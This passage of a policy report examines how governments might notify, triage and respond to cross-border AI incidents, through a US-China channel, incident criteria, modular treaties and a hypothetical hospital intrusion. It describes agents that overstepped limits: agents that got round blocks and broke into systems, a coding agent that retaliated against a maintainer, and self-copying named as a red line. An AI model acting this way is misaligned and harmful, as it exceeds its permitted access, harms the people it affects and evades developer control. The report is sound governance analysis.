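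Chan also told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". In October a security team reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways. It found no evidence of deliberate targeting, and said the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models. If the app had belonged to an American company, Chan's threshold probably would not have required a call, but Triolo's might have, depending on whether the agents' access was unauthorised.

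### China's four phases

China's general emergency system could supply some of the information Beijing would need. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, divides emergency work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The law was not written for AI, but the national emergency plan, as revised in 2025, includes AI security.

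Suppose a Chinese company's agents disrupt hospital computers. In the first phase, before the disruption, authorities should write plans, train teams and stock equipment. In the second phase, agencies collect reports and can issue a warning at one of four levels, coloured from blue to red. Once the disruption is under way, governments can close sites, restrict activities and requisition equipment, which they must return or pay for. Afterwards they repair the damage, assess the losses and investigate the cause.

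This arrangement combines a graded decision rule with the authority to act on it. Chinese officials could probably take over chips in an emergency, a power the Cato Institute opposes giving American officials. But officials cannot tell from a general law what counts as a red-level AI emergency, or whether a misbehaving agent is a cyber incident or an industrial accident. AFP reports that Xi called in the summer for more "early warning and emergency response systems" for AI.

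The four phases also send information up to Beijing but not to other countries. A Chinese ministry could follow every phase without telling an American hospital that the same agents might be in its network. The channel would have to connect to the second phase, so that a warning above a certain level went abroad at the same time as to Chinese provinces.

### Who picks up, and who is left out

Triolo suggests that technical staff at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators could run the channel. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that both countries' leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. The channel therefore needs engineers on duty who can compare technical signs and reach a minister at any hour.

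A crisis line only helps if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China had declined a call between the two defence ministers. To prevent this, the governments could agree on a small duty to acknowledge any message within an hour and say that someone is checking. The caller would then know that the other side is not ignoring the problem, and the reply would reveal nothing about a model or a military network.

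The channel includes only the United States and China. Neither published sentence would have required the United States to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, or China to warn Indonesia about a Chinese model. Host states could ask both governments to promise them copies of any alert that does not concern military systems. Without that promise, they would still depend for warnings on the developer or on a separate agreement with each home state, such as one to form the bank-style crisis groups discussed earlier.

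### Eight criteria for deciding who should act

Gomez and colleagues offer a procedure that could supply the missing threshold. It sorts incidents into three groups: "escalate" if countries must coordinate a response, "alert" if they should share information or help one another, and "discard" if no international response is necessary. An assessor applies eight criteria in order. The last column below shows how an assessor might have judged the Medicare breach on each criterion in August 2026, when OpenAI discovered it.

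| Criterion | Question | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help to cause the incident? | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing rule exclude it, as many do for military use? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights get out, or did the developer lose control? | Arguable |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | Probably, with the attack on Hugging Face |
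| 5. Harm | Is the harm of a recognised type, and is it at least level 4 of 5? | Recognised type, low level |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require countries to coordinate? | Yes, because OpenAI held the logs |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | No |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that threatens other systems? | Yes |

The result depends mainly on the third criterion. If OpenAI lost control of its agent simply because the agent got round the blocks in its way, the case escalates at once, however little damage the agent did. If loss of control requires something worse, such as a model that the company cannot switch off, the assessor continues to the end and the case becomes an alert. An alert is probably the right result, because Australia needed a warning and some technical help, not a joint operation by several governments.

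One of the paper's test cases supports the stricter meaning. After a software maintainer rejected its contribution, an AI coding agent researched him and then targeted him publicly. Gomez and colleagues classified this as loss of control but assigned it only an alert. Two governments using the procedure would need a written definition, because a company and its victims would disagree over the phrase "loss of developer control".

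The procedure leaves out intent because assessors can rarely establish it in the first hours. This suits a channel between rivals. In an article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that an agent's intrusion was not a deliberate attack. If officials had to prove an intrusion was accidental before calling, the most dangerous period would pass before they made the call. Under the eight criteria, they could report the intrusion before the two sides settled the question of intent.

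### What the test on ten incidents found

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking when each would escalate and on what evidence. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected or the amount of data available from the developer, to see which ones affected the result. Five of the ten escalated, two became alerts and three were discarded.

The procedure worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI had a clear role. It led to immediate escalation of a campaign in which state-sponsored hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. It worked much less well for harm that accumulates in small amounts. A single image from Grok or troubling conversation with a chatbot would not have been escalated, so the assessors had to group thousands of them under the fourth criterion.

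Even then, the severity scale caused difficulties. By its numerical descriptions, the Grok images and the psychological harm from chatbots both reached level 3 in several categories but no higher in any, and the procedure has no way to combine categories. Gomez and colleagues still count both cases as escalated because of the combined extent of the harm, but another assessor following the numbers could reasonably have decided otherwise.

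Some harms have no clear start or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This happens in many countries every week, so counting it as cross-border harm would trigger the procedure constantly, but excluding it would mean the procedure misses it. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for unusual changes instead, as banks do with fraud losses. Companies would have to agree on what to count and report it continuously, so that regulators can tell an ordinary week from a bad one.

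The three discarded cases show different gaps. The alleged ricin plot was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Israel's use of AI to select military targets failed the second criterion, although the procedure adds no exclusions to those in existing laws. In the third case, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. This case failed the first criterion because AI had not caused the shooting, even though an earlier warning might have saved lives.

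Better data from developers would still leave gaps. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors, not AI companies, uncovered a cluster of Russian influence campaigns that used AI. Gomez and colleagues also acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every risk and that other people might judge the same facts differently. They recommend trying the procedure in exercises with more varied participants. American and Chinese officials could run such an exercise on past incidents without disclosing anything new.

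### Treaties drafted before a crisis

A procedure for classifying incidents doesn't give anyone the right to act on the result. In a March 2026 Chatham House paper on crisis and AI governance, Wilkinson and colleagues propose that governments draft "off-the-shelf" treaties that they could adopt quickly after a disaster. The treaties would be modular, so states could accept some parts without the rest.

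A modular treaty might have separate parts on notifying other states, helping victims and inspecting models. This would matter for China, which according to Wilkinson and colleagues cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. China could join the first two parts immediately. Under a single all-or-nothing text, the dispute over inspections would also delay simple steps such as exchanging telephone numbers.

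Wilkinson and colleagues propose writing "red lines" into these texts, meaning descriptions of AI risks that the parties agree are unacceptable. One might be a model copying itself to servers outside its developer's control. Governments can agree on such a line more easily before they know whose company will cross it. Unless the treaty also requires notice, an investigation or a shutdown when a company crosses a red line, governments could agree that it had done so and still do nothing.

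The paper also proposes a larger role for public AI safety and security institutes, such as Britain's AISI. Most of these institutes advise governments and monitor risks. Wilkinson and colleagues want them to have a formal mandate to respond to crises and enough money to carry it out. Governments would decide beforehand which conditions trigger emergency decision-making powers, which would remain subject to democratic control. The institutes would also need technical tools, including shutdown procedures, automatic "circuit breakers" and ways to distribute repairs quickly.

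A mandate would have been of limited help to AISI in June 2026, when the American export order cut foreign testers off from Anthropic's newest models. British law can require AISI to respond, but it cannot grant an American licence. The treaty and the mandate therefore have to complement each other. If a treaty guaranteed access for named institutes, each government would know which institute to call and what that institute was allowed to do.

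### Does a crisis open the way to agreement?

The case for drafting treaties in advance rests on how a crisis changes politics. Wilkinson and colleagues think it shortens the time for decisions, weakens those who would block an agreement and makes inaction look too harmful. Besides Chernobyl and the financial crisis, they point to the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017, which strengthened national cyber authorities and helped clarify what states consider unacceptable online.

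These crises had very different results. Only Chernobyl quickly produced binding duties between rival powers, and the IAEA had existed for almost 30 years by then. WannaCry mostly changed national institutions. COVID-19, which the paper treats as a cautionary tale, produced a global agreement on pandemics only in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. Starting from successful treaties and looking back for the crises before them also makes the pattern seem stronger than it is, because crises that led to nothing are easy to forget. Wilkinson and colleagues accept part of this criticism, writing that crises have not reliably produced good governance, and conclude that preparation decides whether the outcome is good.

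An AI crisis could also drive rivals apart. If a Chinese model disabled American hospitals, Congress might demand retaliation long before investigators established that the Chinese government had not ordered it. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend planning how officials will explain a crisis to the public, to avoid panic and misattribution. This advice is sensible but would be hard to follow if the two governments were blaming each other.

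Events in 2026 give the premise some support. In March the paper described AI governance as deadlocked. By September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and entered the Australian portal, the United States and China had at least agreed to set up a channel. Yet Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

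None of the 2026 incidents was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, so they cannot settle the question. Governments can start drafting rules before it is settled, since drafting takes little more than officials' time. Countries without frontier developers could adopt the notification rules among themselves without waiting for a crisis.

### Exchanging plans instead of negotiating rules

Mengesha suggests that companies and governments exchange their planned responses in "if-then" form, with each party describing an event and the action it would take if that event occurred. Rivals may be able to do this even when they cannot agree on a common rule.

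A made-up example shows how this could help. Three organisations exchange the following plans:

- A developer will stop every copy of its model within two hours if one of its agents breaks into an outside computer.
- The cloud company that runs many of those copies will disconnect a customer's machines within six hours, once a second executive has confirmed the request.
- A health ministry will move hospitals to manual procedures within four hours if the model becomes unavailable.

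Comparing the plans reveals two problems, although each plan looks reasonable by itself. The developer may miss its own deadline if it needs the cloud company to disconnect the machines. A prompt shutdown would also leave hospitals without either the model or a manual procedure for up to four hours, unless the ministry hears about the break-in as soon as the developer does. The three could fix both problems in an afternoon beforehand, rather than discover them one at a time during a real incident.

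Washington and Beijing could exchange much simpler statements. Each might explain whom it would contact if a foreign agent entered its power grid, what evidence it would send and how long it would wait for an answer before treating the intrusion as hostile. Neither would have to endorse the other's plan. The climate experiments that Mengesha cites are a reason to expect some benefit, although players in an experiment have far less to hide than two nuclear powers.

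A plan is useful only if its author follows it. A developer could promise a two-hour shutdown to please regulators and never test it. Mengesha's bond would make this costly for the developer. Governments would face no such penalty, and a newly elected minister might not know what the previous government had promised.

### What each arrangement prepares

The arrangements are easy to confuse because each can look like a plan for handling an AI crisis. The table distinguishes notice of an incident from the rule for deciding what to do, the legal authority to do it and the resources it requires.

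| Arrangement | Notice | Decision rule | Authority | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | A line, with no published duty to use it | None | None | None announced |
| China's four phases | Within China | Warning levels | Broad emergency powers | Teams and stocks |
| 1986 convention | Binding duty | General test of danger abroad | None | Permanent contact points |
| Eight criteria | None by themselves | Detailed | None | None |
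| Ready-made treaties and institute mandates | Back-channels and a possible treaty duty | Red lines and triggers | Crisis mandates | Public funding and technical tools |
| Exchange of plans | Of intentions, not incidents | Each party's own | None | A bond, for developers |

Adopting several of these proposals would fill some of the gaps. For example, officials could sort alerts with the eight criteria before sending them through the channel, and by exchanging plans, each side would learn what the other was likely to do next. No combination of the proposals would give a foreign government power over an American or Chinese developer unless the United States or China agreed to a treaty granting that power.

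### Secrecy, false alarms and rivalry

Triolo thinks an incident channel could survive periods of tension, but that its durability will depend on how it protects sensitive information. An American report about an escaped agent might reveal the model's capabilities or an unpatched software flaw to China. The nuclear convention lets a state supply information in confidence. For AI, the first message could be limited to when the activity began, which systems are at risk and what traces defenders should look for. It could leave out the weights, the training methods and the agent's full records.

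Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should be compulsory because developers are almost always the first to see a danger and have the least incentive to report it. Wilkinson and colleagues put more emphasis on trusted ways to share information with governments and on coordination through existing industry bodies. Trust may bring in more candid reports, but OpenAI confirmed the German wiki takeover only after Reuters had reported it, which is a good argument for compulsory reporting.

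Publishing a threshold could also help attackers stay just below it. Gomez and colleagues consider the risk from their own analysis low, because the gaps they describe are in laws that anyone can read. But a government's plan for responding to an intrusion is private, and Washington may not want Beijing to know exactly how much interference it would tolerate. The most useful plans to exchange are therefore those about contacts and deadlines.

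A low threshold would produce many reports. If ten developers each had one reportable intrusion a month, the channel would carry 120 reports a year, more than two a week. That would be easy for engineers on duty to handle but too many for two presidents. Distinguishing alerts from escalations helps, because an alert commits nobody to a response and officials can easily withdraw it if it proves wrong. Sending too few alerts would probably do more harm than sending too many, as long as routine alerts stay with the engineers.

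Rivalry is a harder problem, because the other state may have caused the incident, as in the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. A government could also call a deliberate attack an accident and use the channel to delay retaliation. No procedure can rule this out, but the victim can check the government's account against the technical evidence, and a government caught lying would be much less likely to be believed if one of its models later did escape.

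Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Staff who exchange routine messages every week are more likely to recognise an unusual one, and to believe it. American and Soviet operators sent test messages over the Cold War hotline even when there was nothing to report. Washington and Beijing could begin by discussing incidents that are already public, such as the attack on Hugging Face and the Tencent agents, which would let them compare methods without giving away secrets.

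Export controls could still interrupt that habit. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Global Times reports that two Chinese ministries objected. Either government might suspend technical talks in such a dispute. The two governments could agree now that the duty officers will keep answering even if all other talks stop.

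## One incident under all the arrangements: where jurisdictions conflict

An AI incident can set even friendly governments against each other. The following case, including its times and sums of money, is hypothetical, but the laws are those in force in early December 2026.

A Californian developer rents servers near Dublin from a cloud company. The servers run the developer's model for European customers, including hospitals in Ireland and Poland that rely on it to sort urgent scans. The developer's researchers also run an agent on these servers and ask it to compare hospital waiting times. When a login page blocks the agent, it finds a flaw in laboratory software that hospitals in Britain and Australia both use, and alters records while trying to get further in. At 2 am on Saturday in London (1 pm in Sydney and 6 pm on Friday in San Francisco), the software fails in 20 hospitals.

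| Period | Who knows | Who may lawfully act | What they can reach | Preparations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Hospital staff, who see only failing software | The hospitals | Their own networks | Paper procedures, if staff have practised them |
| First day | British and Australian cyber agencies, then the cloud company, Irish police and the developer | The developer, the cloud company, Irish police with a warrant | The servers near Dublin | Reporting duties, police contact points |
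| First week | All four governments and the European Commission | Also the Commission, and Washington through export controls | The EU market, the developer's offices | EU powers over models, national response teams |
| First month | The public, insurers and lawyers | Courts in each country | Local assets and evidence | Legal assistance treaties, but no fund for victims |

In the first hour, doctors know only that they cannot order blood tests. An earlier attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for London hospitals, halted blood transfusions in the city and affected thousands of patients, according to a minister quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The hospitals can disconnect their own systems without asking anyone. Similarly, LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that the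 British government took services offline after a recent attack on its welfare department, while payments continued.

The agent has been inside the software for two days by then. Existing British rules don't require a hospital to report an intruder who has not yet disrupted anything, but the pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would, according to Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill*. If the software's supplier counted as an IT service provider under the bill, it would also have to warn other hospitals at risk. But according to the government's factsheet *Incident reporting*, this duty would begin only after the supplier had sent the regulator its full notification, which could take three days.

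Australia requires hospitals with intensive care units to report a serious cyberattack within 12 hours, while Britain currently allows 72. Australian investigators therefore start earlier, and nine hours after the failure they trace the connections to Dublin. The cloud company identifies its customer at hour 14. The developer's duty engineer answers at hour 20 and stops the agent at hour 26. Neither victim state has a night-time number for the developer. In October, Britain's cyber security centre and AISI were still considering how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

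On the third day, a program the agent left in one hospital corrupts that hospital's backups, and officials in London begin to ask whether other copies of the model are doing the same elsewhere. The EU's Cybersecurity Reserve can't send anyone to the British and Australian hospitals unless Britain and Australia have arranged access to it. By the end of the month the hospitals are running again, and the governments are arguing about orders, evidence and money.

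### What the Lotus judgment allows

The basic rule on one state's power inside another comes from a court case about a collision at sea. In 1926 the French steamer Lotus hit a Turkish ship in international waters, killing eight people. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected and asked for 6,000 Turkish pounds in compensation for him, according to the judgment reproduced by WorldCourts. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, decided in Turkey's favour by its president's casting vote.

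According to *The Case of the SS "Lotus"*, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state" unless custom or a treaty permits it, but its own courts may judge acts committed abroad. Many lawyers now think the second rule went too far and that a state needs a recognised link to the case. Britain and Australia have one because the damage occurred in their hospitals.

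A British court can therefore hold the developer liable for what happened in Leeds. British officials need Ireland's consent to log into the server near Dublin and stop the agent, even if they have found the password. The American government can order the company's engineers in California to stop the agent, because it would punish any disobedience within the United States. But it would need a law authorising the order, and no general shutdown power exists yet.

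### Britain orders a stop and Washington wants the service running

After the backups are corrupted, a British court orders the developer to stop every copy of the model. American military hospitals use the model, so the White House tells the developer to keep it running.

No international rule ranks one order above the other. Courts can avoid some of these conflicts through comity, the practice of giving weight to another state's laws and interests without being bound by them. In 2024 an Australian federal judge refused to extend an order that would have made X hide a video of a stabbing from users everywhere, partly because the order would have let Australia decide what people in other countries could see. But in 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order for Google to remove certain websites from its search results worldwide. A federal court in California then barred enforcement of that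 order in the United States.

The developer could plead compulsion by a foreign state, arguing that one country's law forced it to break another's. American courts may excuse a violation or reduce the penalty if the company faced severe punishment abroad and tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. English courts also have discretion when a company says that foreign law forbids it to disclose documents, and they consider how likely it is to be prosecuted abroad. A binding order is much stronger evidence of compulsion than a White House telephone call or an ordinary supply contract. Even a successful defence would affect only the company's punishment afterwards, so it would not help a hospital still under attack.

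Narrower orders may avoid the conflict. The developer could stop all its research agents and keep the model answering American doctors, which would satisfy Washington and probably remove the danger in Britain. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in a 1993 insurance case, finding no true conflict between American and British law because the companies could obey both.

A prior agreement by the home state to accept a short pause of agents at a host state's request would settle most of this dispute. So would an Irish procedure for quickly enforcing such requests against the servers. The exchange of "if-then" plans that Mengesha proposes would only reveal the disagreement sooner, although the hospitals could use the extra time to find another supplier.

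### Two instructions for one server

The Irish data protection regulator discovers that the agent copied patient records to the server and orders the developer to erase them. American prosecutors order the developer to preserve everything. If the developer ignores the regulator, it risks a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Anyone who destroys the evidence to obstruct the American investigation risks up to 20 years in prison.

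The legal conflict is smaller than it looks, because the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) exempts data needed for legal claims from the right to erasure and lets a regulator restrict the use of data instead of having it erased. The Irish regulator could therefore have the records kept in a sealed copy that only investigators may open.

The conflict over the physical machine is harder to resolve. Irish police want to remove it, which means switching it off, but British investigators want it left on because its working memory may contain passwords the agent was using, and these are lost when the power is cut. Ireland decides because the machine is in its territory. British investigators can request the evidence through mutual legal assistance, the formal process for one country's authorities to collect evidence for another's, but the memory will be gone long before they get an answer.

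A written evidence protocol would settle how the police forces should handle the server. A technician would disconnect it from the internet, copy its memory, and only then switch it off and copy the disks. Each state would get the same copy, with a digital fingerprint to verify it. A hotline without such a protocol would let the police forces start arguing sooner, but someone might still switch the server off before they agreed, and the contents of its memory would be lost.

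### Logs that may not leave

The server's location may not keep its data from American investigators. In 2013 American prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and the company fought the demand in court for more than four years. Congress ended the case in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. An American court can also order the developer to produce its own records, such as the agent's logs.

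European law may forbid the same transfer. Under the GDPR, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Without one, the company can still transfer data on other grounds, including important public interests and, in some cases, protecting a patient's life. Its lawyers would have to decide over a weekend whether any of these grounds covers the hospital logs.

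Some countries have blocking statutes, which forbid companies to comply with certain foreign demands. A French law bars people from giving commercial or technical information to foreign proceedings except through treaty channels. A British law of 1980 lets a minister forbid handing over documents to a foreign court or authority. American courts don't treat such laws as decisive. In a 1987 case about a plane crash, the Supreme Court held that the French statute did not prevent an American judge from ordering a French company to produce evidence. The judge should weigh how important and specific the request is, where the information originated, whether it can be obtained another way, and what each state has at stake.

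Britain and Australia have CLOUD Act agreements with the United States, in force since 2022 and 2024 respectively. Their police can send orders directly to American providers when investigating serious crime, as long as the orders do not target people in the United States. The agreements may be of limited use here, because they cover data that a provider holds for its users and probably not the logs of a research agent that the developer ran for itself.

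British and Australian police would then have to use mutual legal assistance. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime offers a quicker first step. Its members keep contact points open around the clock and can ask one another to preserve data for at least 60 days, but preserving the logs does not let anyone read them. All these routes are mainly for criminal investigations, and Australia never opened one in the Medicare case. A health department that needs the logs to repair a laboratory system has no comparable right.

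Governments can also restrict the information they share. Britain has committed to limiting international information sharing under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. That list covers all the states in this case, but might exclude a hospital in Singapore that uses the same laboratory software.

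A short technical warning without patient data would be enough for most defenders and avoid much of the privacy problem. A joint team working inside the developer's systems would settle the conflict over the full logs if the privacy regulators and the American export authorities had approved its access beforehand. With only a reporting duty, Australia would learn that the logs existed but would not get access to them.

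### Claims on the same 100 million dollars

Suppose the developer has a $100 million insurance policy. British hospitals claim $180 million, Australian hospitals $60 million, and Irish customers who lost the service $10 million.

Each country's courts can hear claims about damage in their own territory, usually under local law. Tran notes that countries differ in their standards of compensation and in the ability of their courts and institutions to deal with such cases. She mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but even that small case raised questions about which court should hear it and whose law applied.

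A hospital that wins compensation in a Sydney court may still have to collect it in California. Courts there generally recognise foreign judgments for compensation, but the statute they use excludes fines and taxes. The hospital could therefore be paid while an Australian regulator's fine goes unpaid.

If the Australian claimants collect from the insurer first, they could receive their full $60 million. The remaining $40 million would cover only 21 per cent of the British and Irish claims. If all claimants received the same proportion, each would get 40 per cent of their claim: $72 million for the British hospitals, $24 million for the Australian ones and $4 million for the Irish customers. Each country therefore has reason to freeze the developer's local accounts early, as bank regulators do when they ring-fence a subsidiary. A wealthy developer could pay everyone in full, and then the dispute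 would mostly be about delay.

The developer might also try to pass on its liability. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes new terms from one large AI provider that make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term cannot help here, because the agent belonged to the developer and the victims never signed the contract. The term would matter if a customer had been running the agent. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill two US senators announced in October, would expose both builders and business users to civil and criminal liability when their agents hack something.

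The rule used for oil spills, which pays claimants in proportion to their claims, would settle this conflict. A public register of developers' insurance would only let claimants learn sooner that $100 million was not enough to cover their claims.

### Ireland's shutdown and Poland's hospitals

On the third day, the Irish government wants to disconnect all the developer's servers near Dublin. This would protect the British and Australian hospitals from any other agents there, but the hospitals in Poland would lose the system that sorts their urgent scans.

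International law gives Ireland little guidance. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of other states. Britain could cite this ruling to argue that Ireland should disconnect the servers. But governments disagree about how far the duty applies to private computers, and the judgment provides no method for weighing harm to a patient in Leeds against harm to one in Kraków. Poland can protest but cannot order a data centre in Ireland to stay open.

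Irish authorities also need a basis in domestic law for the disconnection. A police warrant lets them seize computers as evidence, but a judge might not accept using one to shut down a service for half of Europe. A court injunction against the data centre's operator might work better if a hospital under attack could obtain one in time.

TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, recommends knowing which passwords and network connections an agent can use, so that staff can revoke its access to one system without affecting the rest. If the developer had kept research agents on separate machines, Ireland could have disconnected those machines within minutes. The Polish hospitals could then have had three hours to switch to manual sorting before the other servers stopped.

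This separation would settle the conflict, as long as the agent hadn't spread to the customers' machines. A list of dependent hospitals would only reveal the conflict, but it would be well worth having. Without it, Ireland might learn about the Polish patients only after it had disconnected their hospitals.

### The same weekend with a crisis group

A crisis group for the developer, like those for international banks, might improve the outcome. This report adapts the following version from the banking rules; it is not an existing proposal for this kind of incident.

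The United States, Ireland, Britain, Australia and the European Commission belong to the group, and the developer keeps an engineer on call for it. Their cooperation agreement has five main terms:

- Any member that suspects the developer's model of causing harm tells all the others and the developer within an hour.
- At the request of any two members, the developer cuts its research agents off from outside systems for up to 12 hours. A longer or wider shutdown needs the consent of the state that has legal power over the servers or the company.
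- Named investigators from every member hold American licences and privacy approvals in advance.
- The developer copies evidence in an agreed order and gives each member the same technical findings.
- The developer's insurance pays claims in equal proportion, and its deposit covers the first week's emergency costs.

The group would not help in the first hour, when the hospitals don't know that AI is involved. By hour 2, the British and Australian agencies notice that the same software has failed in both countries. They don't know which developer to call, or whether to call one at all, so they send the suspicious network addresses to every frontier developer's group. Having to contact every group is a weakness of setting up a separate one for each company, and it is manageable only because there are few such companies.

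At hour 3 the developer finds the hospitals' addresses in its agent's logs. Britain and Australia request the pause, and the agent loses its outside connections at hour 4, 22 hours earlier than before. Most of the time saved comes from asking the developers directly instead of tracing the connections through Dublin. The saving depends on the developer having logs it can search within an hour, which OpenAI did not seem to have in the summer of 2026.

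By the end of the first day, the joint team has told all the hospitals which programs to remove, so the backups survive the third day. The Irish authorities leave the customers' servers running because they can see that the agent never reached them. The hospitals use the deposit to hire specialists, and their lawyers have less reason to rush to claim the insurance money first.

The group could still fail. Bank cooperation agreements are generally not legally binding, and Switzerland set aside its prepared plan for Credit Suisse when the crisis came. The American government could revoke the licences or tell the developer to ignore the pause. Tran expects governments in fast, complicated crises to have strong incentives to act alone, though she thinks very high stakes may also push them to cooperate. Poland would not be a member, because a group small enough to meet within an hour has to leave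 out most host states. Ireland would have to represent the countries its servers supply, or at least warn them.

Britain may soon be able to suggest such an arrangement. According to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, it takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants a "Manchester Compact" agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts would check how they manage risks. IT Pro's *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* reports that a House of Lords committee found in November that Britain's own crisis plans were outdated.

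### The earlier cases compared

The hospitals needed someone who could stop a server in Ireland within hours, explain what the agent had done, and pay for repairs in two other countries. The earlier cases cover these three tasks separately.

| Case | Holder of power | Resource | Trigger | Reach | Speed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok blocks | Malaysian and Indonesian regulators | Network blocking | Prohibited content, weak safeguards | Users in each country | 16–17 days after the first known date | Regulator restores access when the company meets conditions |
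| Medicare breach | OpenAI, which chose when to report | Its logs and engineers | Its own discovery | Its agents' activity anywhere | 84 days to first notice | Government review, full report withheld |
| Anthropic suspension | US Commerce Department | Export licences | "Unacceptable risk" | Foreign users; in practice, everyone | One evening | No hearing; customer sued after 11 days |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Information, model access, market bans, fines | Systemic risk or apparent infringement | EU market | Possibly the same day for interim measures | EU courts |
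| British supplier directions (proposed) | Senior minister | Orders to a supplier's customers | National security risk | Organisations in Britain | Immediate, without consultation | Annual figures to Parliament |
| California's shutdown power (proposed) | State officials | Shutdown order | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat | Companies in California and the servers they control | Immediate | Court can suspend the order |
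| Bank resolution | Home authority, with hosts | Capital placed in subsidiaries | Bank no longer viable | The bank and its foreign subsidiaries | Five days to prepare for Credit Suisse | Courts, preferably through compensation |
| Oil spills | Insurers and the 1992 Fund | Insurance and industry levies | Pollution, or a grave and imminent threat of it | Damage in member states | Months to years | Courts where the pollution occurred |
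| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | ENISA | Contracted specialists | Government request after a serious incident | EU members and approved outsiders | Decision within 48 hours for members | ENISA reports to the Commission |
| US–China channel | The two governments | A communication line | "Incident", undefined | Each other | No published deadline | None published |
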